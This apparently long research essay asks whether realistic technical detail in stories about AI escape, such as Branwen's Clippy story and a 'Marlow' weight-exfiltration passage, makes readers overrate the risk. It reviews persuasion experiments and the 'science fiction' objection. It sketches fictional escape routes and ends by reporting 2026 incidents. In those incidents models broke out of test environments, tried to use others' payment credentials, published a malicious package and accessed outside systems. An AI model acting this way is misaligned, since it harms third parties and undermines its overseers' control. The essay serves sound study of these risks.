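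Branwen hoped that people would first read the story without the links and take it for made-up jargon, then read it again and discover that the papers exist. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many would bother, and another commenter guessed that ten people would skim the story for every one who read it twice. Skimmers can see that Branwen has sources but not what the sources show, so for them the links serve as a sign of competence, even when the papers contain good evidence.

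### Are experts harder to persuade?

Experts can recognise irrelevant technical detail in their own field. Weisberg's experts rated circular explanations no higher when they mentioned the brain, and experts in the online study rated them lower. The storage engineer who reads about Marlow already knows how file copying works, so he can ignore the terabytes and ask why the company had only one alarm.

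Yet expertise didn't make people in the online study reliably better at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some experts rated circular explanations two or three out of three. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own subject. They also describe an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts did better, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66.

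Experts may also stop trusting a story because of a mistake that other readers miss. In Branwen's story, Clippy pays for its computing power by exploiting a flaw in a new cryptocurrency. The flaw lies in how the currency's secret proofs handle floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. A cryptography researcher commented on LessWrong that no such proofs use floating-point numbers. He had noticed errors every time the story touched on a subject he knew, and this made him doubt that Branwen knew as much as the constant jargon implied. Branwen replied that he had chosen the flaw deliberately, because cryptocurrency projects are always losing millions through blunders that nobody would have believed. The researcher was not satisfied, and began to explain why the mathematics makes such a system impractical. (AI 2027 later drew similar expert criticism over its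 forecasting model.)

The error hardly affects the probability of the outcome, because Clippy could have stolen the money another way, and later in the story it does, by tricking employees of a game company. But the researcher had good reason to lower his trust in the parts he couldn't check. If accurate details are evidence of an author's competence, errors must be evidence against it. He would have been wrong to conclude from the error that AI systems can't escape, since Branwen's knowledge of cryptography has little to do with whether they can.

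The story could have avoided the dispute by leaving out the floating-point numbers and saying only that Clippy found a flaw in a cryptocurrency. That is more probable than Clippy finding that particular flaw, and it gives an expert nothing to correct. But a layperson might have found the vaguer version less convincing, so the same detail can persuade some readers and put off others.

Experts can also find problems with a story's coherence that others miss. One commenter, who had read many of the papers that Branwen cites, reread the opening several times and still couldn't work out how HQU was supposed to be built. He couldn't tell, for example, whether the AI that remembers its past tasks is a single network or a series of them. A reader outside the field would see no contradiction in the same pages. So laypeople can check a story's coherence only when they understand what its parts are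 supposed to do.

Branwen's story moves from machine learning to cryptocurrency, the Linux operating system and nanotechnology, and nobody is an expert in all of them. A machine learning researcher who objects to the account of HQU's training may have no opinion about the cryptocurrency theft and read that part as a layperson.

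## What have experiments with stories about AI and similar risks found?

A vivid scenario about AI should have little effect on people who work on AI if experts are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts.

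The scenario came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about the race to build superhuman AI. Other participants read either a summary of the case for worrying about AI by computer scientist Stuart Russell or an older warning by technologist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The rest read a WIRED news article about AI that does not mention catastrophe.

No text had a clear effect. After reading, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but both changes could be due to chance. Those who read the emotional scenario responded much like those who read the news article. Field interprets this as evidence that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text cannot shift.

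The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a full point on Field's five-point scale. If the scenario had moved one reader in four by one point, the effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations, and the comparison would detect it about one time in ten.

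Asking people the same questions before and after reading makes the comparison more precise. If the two sets of answers correlated at .7, Field could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.6, but that is nearly twice the average effect of stories on beliefs in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis. Field's results therefore make it unlikely that the scenario converted many experts, but they don't rule out that it persuaded a few.

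Some experts counterargued in their written comments. One complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that its author had naively extended a line on a graph. Russell's summary got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing. But none of the nine statements involved giving a probability, and an expert could think that people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe and still put it at 10%.

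### Stories about the reader's own life

Much larger experiments have tested stories about other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses AI to help people write about a possible future as if it were happening to them. One experiment was about cuts to US science funding, and the other about cyberattacks on satellites.

Participants first answered questions about their lives, and the system used the answers to write the opening of a story. In the science experiment, the story's opening had the participant facing a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Participants then continued the story for about six minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. One comparison group read a fixed, expert-written story about the same subject.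 Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the co-written stories changed people than each alternative did. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine the risk felt, and "attitudes" are mainly views on how much the risk matters and how much to spend on it.

| Subject | Compared with | Closeness | Attitudes |
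|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attacks (894 people) | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attacks | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that most people already had firm views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. AI also gets a lot of news coverage, so the science funding experiment may better indicate how a story about AI would affect attitudes.

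People who knew little about the subject changed more. Compared with the expert-written story, the co-written one raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.32 among people unfamiliar with science funding. Among the rest, it raised closeness by 0.16 and hardly changed attitudes. The satellite results were in the same direction, but the difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

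This pattern could mean that newcomers are easy to mislead, or that they have more to learn. Many participants in the satellite experiment said they had discovered how much of their daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. That dependence is real and is a good reason to care more about protecting satellites. The experiments cannot show how much of the change in attitudes this dependence justified, and they did not measure how likely participants thought an attack was.

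Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the system to absorb people in their stories, but narrative transportation seems to have played a small role. They combined the two experiments and estimated how much closeness and transportation contributed to the co-written stories' larger effect on attitudes compared with the expert-written ones. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 standard deviations, closeness that led to transportation for another 0.05, and transportation alone for none. This analysis is correlational, because participants reported their closeness, transportation and attitudes in the same session. It also assumes that closeness leads to transportation. If transportation leads to closeness instead, it may matter more.

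Specific details drew both praise and criticism. In the science stories, the 14-month wait was the second most common target of each. Some people thought nobody would wait that long, while others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts would cause it. In the terms used for the Marlow passage, the second group accepted the outcome but rejected the causal route.

The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, which accounted for 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms. One participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet these stories changed attitudes more than the science stories did, so a story can persuade readers on average even if some find it far-fetched. Two people also objected to invented details about their own lives, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

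Other participants became so caught up in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Similarly, somebody reading about Marlow could finish the passage wondering whether Ilse Brandt will lose her job, without having thought about how companies should guard their models.

### More worried, but more convinced?

Experiments with stories about AI have mostly measured concern. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on how many people were affected. All the stories raised concern among the 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. The single-victim versions raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale, apparently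 because people found them more vivid.

A reader learns more about the size of a problem from statistics than from one victim's story, but the stories caused more concern. This fits the idea that vividness can affect people separately from evidence. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than based on a news report. The experiment measured how concerned people were, but it didn't measure how likely they thought the risks were.

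Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society, or about its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. A headline can therefore raise concern with no characters and almost no technical detail. To measure what a story adds beyond mentioning a danger, a researcher would have to compare it with a short statement of the same danger, rather than with no message at all.

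Worry about a risk and belief that it is likely can move in opposite directions. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned British audiences before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film in which abrupt climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Viewers came out more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They also had difficulty telling the film's science from its inventions. The viewers had chosen to see the film, and there was no randomly assigned comparison group. Still, a researcher who had asked only about worry would have concluded that the film made climate disasters more believable.

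*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million Americans. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams et al., 1986) compared national polls taken just before and just after the broadcast and found that opinions had hardly changed. By then Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for nearly 40 years, and most had presumably made up their minds.

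### Robots on screen

A film can also make a technology easier to picture without making people want it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about a man who says he has built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing.

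Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer might do. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use one. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel that such robots fitted their own lives, and those who felt that way were more willing to use them. However, Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea can also put people off. With only 56 students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect on willingness.

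Their review of earlier work includes an experiment by Rapp and colleagues (2014) that is more directly about realism. People used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but they did so less when the story's setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary. If this also holds for stories about AI, readers would be more likely to take the alarm threshold as fact in the Marlow passage, which is set in a normal office, than in a story about a starship. However, the experiment used ordinary factual questions, not questions about the probability of future events.

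Surveys are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because people choose what they watch. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. Asked what came to mind when they thought of AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. But how much science fiction people watched did not predict whether they became more or less supportive of AI over the six months.

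Within that average, watching science fiction was associated with growing support for AI among people who followed technology news closely, but with falling support among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. Following a group over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but these are still correlations, and some other interest could explain both what people watch and how their opinions change. The survey also measured support for AI, not what people expected of it.

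For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after, and asked separately what they could imagine and what they expected. When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, many described something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, while their good futures were vague or looked like the present with better household robots. Most did not expect the terrible futures to happen as the films showed them. They thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they often said anything so extreme was 100 or 200 years away.

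This seems to conflict with Carroll's finding that imagining an election result makes it seem more likely. But the films may have raised the probabilities the students gave, and interviews cannot show whether that happened. The students also knew that the films were exaggerated. Many knew that a film needs conflict, which gave them a specific reason to discount what they pictured. A realistic scenario gives readers less reason to do so.

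### Experiments that asked for a probability

A few researchers have measured how likely people think an AI catastrophe is before and after trying to change their minds, but with arguments instead of stories. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal series of polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. About 570 Americans said how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then read one short argument and answered again.

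In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Before participants read anything, their mean estimate of the risk was 24% and the median was 11%.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three arguments least likely to raise people's estimates, but also among the three that people rated most compelling. Readers may therefore call a scenario compelling without changing their estimates, so asking whether a story convinced them can't replace asking what they believe.

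How the question was asked also made a large difference. People gave lower probabilities when they chose from ranges, which included "less than 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number. With a slider they changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Stories seldom include objections to their own plots, so readers would have to think of the objections themselves.

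*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk about why superhuman AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

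| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | −4 |

As in the science funding experiment, newcomers changed most. Kestin and Soares report that before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who did not, but afterwards the newcomers' probabilities were higher. This makes the change harder to explain as learning alone, because newcomers who had only caught up with what the others knew should have ended at about the same level. They may have raised their probabilities too far because the case was fresh in their minds, or because they had not yet come across the best replies to it.

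That is only a possible explanation. The people who knew most about the subject may have differed in other ways, and only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Everybody had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no comparison group, the speaker was one of the study's two authors, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing him. The event consisted of arguments and questions, so it does not show whether a story would have had the same effect.

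### A test that would isolate the effect

No published experiment appears to have varied the technical detail in an AI story and then asked readers to estimate the probability of such events. The Marlow passage could be used for one. All participants would read the same plot. Half would also get technical details that give no evidence about whether the story could happen, such as the half-gigabyte pieces, the names Marlow gives them and the cluster in Rotterdam. The other half would get the same number of words about the rain that weekend and what Ilse Brandt had for lunch.

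Both versions would have to include the real information that a model is a set of files, along with the password and the alarm, which are part of the causal route to the escape. The versions would then differ only in how technically realistic they seemed. If readers of the technical version thought an escape more likely, the researchers could conclude that it had persuaded them too much, without knowing how likely an escape really is.

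Half the readers of each version would learn that it was a short story, and half that it was a forecast by a research group. They would have to write down which it was before starting, because many of Green and Brock's readers forgot the label. Precise details are weak evidence of a forecaster's competence, so a very small rise in belief could be reasonable among people who thought they were reading a forecast. It would be harder to defend among people who knew the story was invented.

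After reading, everyone would estimate how likely the outcome, the causal route and the full story were in the next ten years. The question about the outcome should come first, so that the other two cannot influence the most important answer. For the full story, people should be able to answer "one in a million", because a slider marked in whole percentages cannot distinguish that from one in a thousand.

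The researchers should also include a group that reads an unrelated story and another that gets the technical details as a plain list. If the list raised credence as much as the story did, storytelling would not be the cause. They should also measure transportation, and not assume that a more lifelike version will have a stronger effect. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, an illustrated long text and a short text. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response, although the researchers had expected it to.

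The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 1,570. If readers' credences have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these effects are 5 points and 2.5 points. Detecting a rise as small as the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll would then take nearly 6,000 people per group. Ashkinaze and colleagues had about 300 per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, while Field had 22.

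Some questions need more people than the simple formula suggests. To test whether detail affects readers of a forecast more than readers of fiction, the researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own margin of error. If those differences were 0.2 standard deviations apart, the researchers would need about 785 people per group.

Researchers could use fewer participants if they also asked about the outcome before the reading. If the earlier and later answers correlated at .7, about half as many people would be enough. But someone who has just answered 4% may repeat it to be consistent, so it would be better to ask the first time a week or two before the reading.

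The researchers should survey the same people again several weeks after reading. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 62% of their participants a second time. At that rate, each group would need about 630 people at the start to have 390 at the end. In the second survey, the researchers should also ask whether the passage was fiction or a forecast. Appel and Richter suggested that people stop discounting a claim once they forget its source. If so, readers of the short story who have forgotten it was fiction should give higher probabilities than those who remember.

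## Does realism answer the objection "that's just science fiction"?

A reader who brings up Marlow's escape at dinner may hear that it's just science fiction. AI researchers used to say the same about worries that AI could cause human extinction. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist comment piece, a researcher with ten years in the field recalls that researchers were too quick to dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant, although many of the researchers did not know the arguments themselves.

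The objection can mean at least four things: that the claim comes from fiction, that it resembles fiction, that fiction has a poor record of predicting the future, or that nobody has explained how the event could happen. A realistic story can help only with the last of these.

Someone who expects AI systems to escape only because she has seen it in films has no good reason to expect it, but other people may have reached the same idea without the films. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter traces the campaign against autonomous weapons to specialists such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for such robots to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Pointing to those reasons answers the charge that the worry came from Hollywood. A story's realism doesn't answer it, because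 the author may have had good reasons or may have watched the same films as everybody else.

Resemblance to fiction lowers a claim's probability only if false claims resemble fiction more often than true ones do. In Bayesian terms,

odds after = odds before × P(resembles fiction | true) / P(resembles fiction | false)

Writers have imagined so many futures that almost any claim about a powerful new technology resembles some story. If 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims resemble one, the resemblance isn't evidence either way. If only 60% of true claims did, compared with 80% of false ones, a reader who thought an AI escape had a 4% chance of happening should lower that to about 3%. Nobody knows the real figures, but Bostrom's good-story bias gives some reason to think that exciting false claims spread further than dull ones.

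How well fiction has predicted the future matters most to people who treat stories as forecasts. Nearly every story turns out wrong when taken as a whole, however much its author knows. A fair test would therefore check whether the outcomes in old stories happened, and in the way the stories described, and it would include forgotten stories. People usually cite the cases that suit them. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, the historian says she finds some science fiction "terrifyingly prescient". Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine provides everything and the main character never needs to leave her room.

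The campaign group ControlAI's guide for supporters, *Handling Common Reactions*, recommends answering "this sounds like science fiction" with examples of what AI can already do and of inventions that experts once dismissed. It cites the computer executive Ken Olsen, who said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. Olsen's mistake shows that experts can wrongly dismiss a technology, but not how often they do, and a sceptic could point to predicted technologies that never became common, such as flying cars.

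The remaining complaint is that nobody has explained how a program could get out of a building. The Marlow passage describes one way, which is for the program to send its files through a server it already uses for work. A plain list of steps would answer the complaint just as well, and either one shows at most that an escape is possible.

The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* shows how a realistic story can explain one part of a danger and leave the rest unexplained. In it, militaries build tiny drones that fly up to people's heads and set off an explosive charge. Terrorists then get hold of the drones and carry out mass killings around the world. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, wrote in an op-ed excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017), that the film's slick production "helps to gloss over its leaps of logic" and that it was "very much science fiction".

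Yet Scharre granted that the technology exists. As Mind Matters (2018) reports, he doubted four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Realistic drones are not evidence for any of these. Because Scharre had said exactly what he doubted, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues were able to defend the film point by point, and Scharre welcomed the exchange in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

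### Generalising from fictional evidence

People can also take fiction too seriously, by drawing conclusions about the real world from things an author invented for a story. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he says that when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply mentions *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

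He argues that a story can't be a rational forecast because it has no way to express uncertainty. His example is a scene in which a man creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. The scene is unreadable, and an author would normally have to decide which weapon the man is holding, even if the character himself didn't know.

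Yudkowsky next objects to taking questions about the future from fiction. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a claim that takes 100 bits of information to specify, which makes it one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. If all of them were equally likely, 98 bits of evidence would narrow them down to four, and two more bits would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find the few possibilities worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has let a scriptwriter choose the possibility instead of using evidence to find it.

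Films also influence which questions people ask. *The Terminator* suggests a war between humans and robot armies, so people wonder who would win. They are less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way its developers build it. Yudkowsky remarks that a good way to corrupt the debate would be to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*.

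Yudkowsky thinks that viewers treat the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as though it had happened on another planet. He does not think they believe the films, since people who had watched them did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war. He once treated fiction as a historical case himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was arguing about the condition of a fictional character.

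The fallacy can make people worry too little as well as too much. Someone who expects AI to attack humanity because the AI Skynet does in *The Terminator* is reasoning from a film, and so is someone who thinks AI is safe because Skynet is ridiculous or because the heroes win.

### Does a realistic story escape the argument?

A realistic story avoids some of these problems. Readers of the Marlow passage are unlikely to picture an army of robots, and a real company could usefully ask the questions it raises, such as who checks the disk. A realistic story may also contain facts that are true outside the story. Yudkowsky insists that an issue has to be "argued in its own right", and the fact that a model is a set of files can be part of such an argument.

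The passage still describes only one possible future. Its author had to choose one server, one alarm and one threshold, and could not write that the threshold was 200 gigabytes with 30% probability. Branwen makes a rare attempt to include uncertainty in a story by listing five possible causes for HQU's sudden leap, but they cover only one step of the plot.

Realism may even make it easier to treat a story as a historical case. An engineer who said in a meeting, "But that's how Skynet got out," would expect people to laugh. If he said, "But Marlow got out through the shared server," his colleagues might discuss the server. That could be useful if it led them to check their own server, but Marlow's fictional success isn't evidence that such attempts succeed.

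The only evidence Yudkowsky allows from fiction is the author's choices. He says he could properly have argued that Vinge chose to portray Tunç as crippled, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's own forecast. An expert's choice of plot can therefore be some evidence, though weaker evidence than a scenario its author sincerely offers as a best guess.

### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock found no sign that readers protect themselves from fictional evidence by discounting anything labelled as fiction, and later researchers tried stronger labels. In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), Appel and Maleckar first asked 135 students what they expected of news stories, fiction and "fake" stories, meaning untrue ones intended to deceive. The answers showed that the students knew what the labels meant. On a five-point scale, they rated news above 4 for trustworthiness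 and usefulness, fiction at about 3 and fake stories at about 2. They expected to become most absorbed in fiction.

In the second study, 186 members of a British online panel read a short version of "Murder at the Mall" with one of the three labels, or an unrelated story. They then rated statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

| Story and label | Belief that patients are dangerous (1–7) | Absorption (1–7) |
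|---|---|---|
| Murder, labelled fiction | 4.94 | 4.28 |
| Murder, labelled non-fiction | 4.79 | 4.41 |
| Murder, labelled fake | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | 4.06 |

Compared with people who had not read the story, even readers who knew it was fake thought patients were more dangerous. The effect was more than half as large as when the story was labeled fiction. The fake label also made readers less absorbed, and Appel and Maleckar's analysis suggests that this partly explains why the label weakened the effect. If so, some readers resisted the fake story because it absorbed them less, rather than because they reasoned that an invented murder proves nothing. The fake and non-fiction labels led to different beliefs only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

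The study had about 40 people per label, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the fiction and non-fiction labels. It also used only one story and did not collect probability estimates.

A factual label may still change how people read. In *Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006), 392 students read a speech that they thought was either real or from a drama. Students who don't usually enjoy thinking hard examined the arguments more closely when they thought the speech was real, unless the subject affected them personally, in which case everyone examined the arguments closely. Overall, the speech was no more persuasive when students thought it was real. Calling an AI scenario a forecast may therefore make people read it more carefully without making it more persuasive. However, *Amazing but true*, a study of story synopses, website vignettes and longer narratives, suggests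 that readers rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they update their beliefs about the world.

None of these studies used the label "science fiction", which indicates a story's genre as well as whether it is true. In the nearest test, *The genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2017), people read the same story in either a contemporary or a science fiction setting. Readers of the science fiction version thought it had less literary merit and understood it less well. They put less effort into working out what the characters were thinking and more into understanding the story's world. According to the research blog OnFiction (2018), they tried just as hard to follow the plot.

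That result suggests a practical reason to set an AI story in an ordinary office, but the effect may depend on how much of the setting changes. In *The literary genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2020) turned a realistic story into science fiction by changing only one word, and readers' comprehension and their ratings of its merit stayed the same. Neither experiment measured whether readers believed the story's claims about the future.

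### Believing a claim and defending it in public

All of these experiments measured what people thought or felt in private. The science fiction label might have more effect on what they are willing to say. Suppose a civil servant reads the Marlow passage and raises her estimate of the chance of an AI escape from 4% to 7%. She may still not mention the risk to her minister if her only source is a short story.

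The campaign against autonomous weapons suggests that this worry can delay action for years. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) reports that when scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared the issue would be called science fiction and they would be accused of spreading Hollywood fears. They launched their campaign only in 2013, six years after scientists had begun to warn about the weapons. Carpenter's evidence comes from interviewing campaigners and attending their events, so it cannot show how much sooner the groups would have acted without the label.

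The public cared less about the link to science fiction than the campaigners did. In Good Authority, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans in which calling the weapons "killer robots" made no overall difference to how many people opposed them. Asking people first which science fiction films they had seen made no overall difference either. Only people who had seen many such films were more opposed, and reminding them of the films strengthened their opposition.

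Yudkowsky suggests in his essay that a two-hour film could badly distort a viewer's judgment. In this survey, reminders of such films had no measurable effect on most people. But a question about a film is a much weaker influence than the film itself, and the survey measured support for a policy rather than beliefs about the chance of a disaster.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether realism makes readers more willing to take AI escape seriously in public. Researchers could give people a realistic story, a *Terminator*-like story or a plain argument, then ask how likely an AI escape is and whether they would sign a public letter about it under their own name. If both stories produced the same probability estimates but more readers of the realistic one were willing to sign, realism would have made the claim more respectable without making it seem more likely.

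### Would better stories help?

Campaigners on AI risk have often complained about *The Terminator*. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that journalists at first put a Terminator in every article about the group's work on AI risk. She objects that the film leads people to imagine a malevolent machine, whereas real AI systems aren't malevolent.

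Opponents can use the same image. At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, Carpenter noticed that no campaigner mentioned *Terminator* or *RoboCop* when speaking on the floor. Defenders of the weapons were the ones who brought up science fiction, to portray the campaigners' case as hype. The campaigners had adopted the name "killer robots" partly because they could not avoid comparisons with science fiction. One disarmament veteran advised them to mention it first and then turn to the real world. Their reports used phrases such as "meaningful human control", and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

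This history supports a modest case for realism. People will picture something when they hear about dangerous AI, and a model copying files is closer to what researchers worry about than a robot with red eyes. Realism also removes an easy reason to dismiss the subject, since students in Vicsek and Pinter's interviews discounted films because they knew films exaggerate.

Many advocates of new stories, however, want ones in which AI turns out well. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored competitions to imagine such futures, including a world in which a central AI distributes goods fairly. Javorsky argues that people must imagine a risk before they can reduce it, and a good future before they can steer towards it. But a hopeful story is no better evidence than a frightening one, and a detailed account of a fair AI economy could make readers too confident that it will happen.

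Critics can also dismiss a realistic story as science fiction, as happened to *Slaughterbots* and to the Citrini memo on unemployment. They can even call a case a story when it is presented as an argument. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book offers an argument and does "not just rattle off a bunch of gloomy stories". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) nevertheless called their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Adding realistic detail would not answer the charge that nothing could prove the case wrong. For example, the Marlow passage is easy to prove wrong, because no such copying will begin on 3 March, but its failure would not be evidence about whether AI systems can escape.

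Errors are another risk. The cryptographer who noticed Branwen's floating-point numbers stopped trusting the rest of the story, and an opponent in a public debate could use one such mistake to discredit all of it. But a mistake may harm the author's reputation more than it changes readers' minds. In a 2011 experiment by Green and Donahue, summarised by Institute for PR, some of the 160 participants read a story they believed was factual, then learned it was wrong, either by accident or because the author had lied. They thought much less of an author who had lied, but they kept the beliefs they had formed from the story. Some readers might therefore still believe an AI story with an embarrassing error but be unwilling to cite it.

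### When models really did get out

In 2026 AI models did some of what these stories describe. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis.

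In all four cases, the model's task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When these attempts failed, it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

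Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation, that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

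These events are better evidence than any story, but they support only part of Marlow's escape.

| In the Marlow passage | In Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|
| The model reaches computers outside the company | Yes, through a connection left open by mistake |
| Nobody notices in time | Yes; Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, and one from January came to light in August |
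| The model disguises what it is doing | Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence |
| The model sets out to copy itself | No; the models kept to the exercises they had been given |

The incidents happened because somebody had set up a test environment incorrectly. The models were working without the usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents refute the claim that an AI entering outside computers without permission is just science fiction, but not the same claim about an AI that secretly plans to leave.

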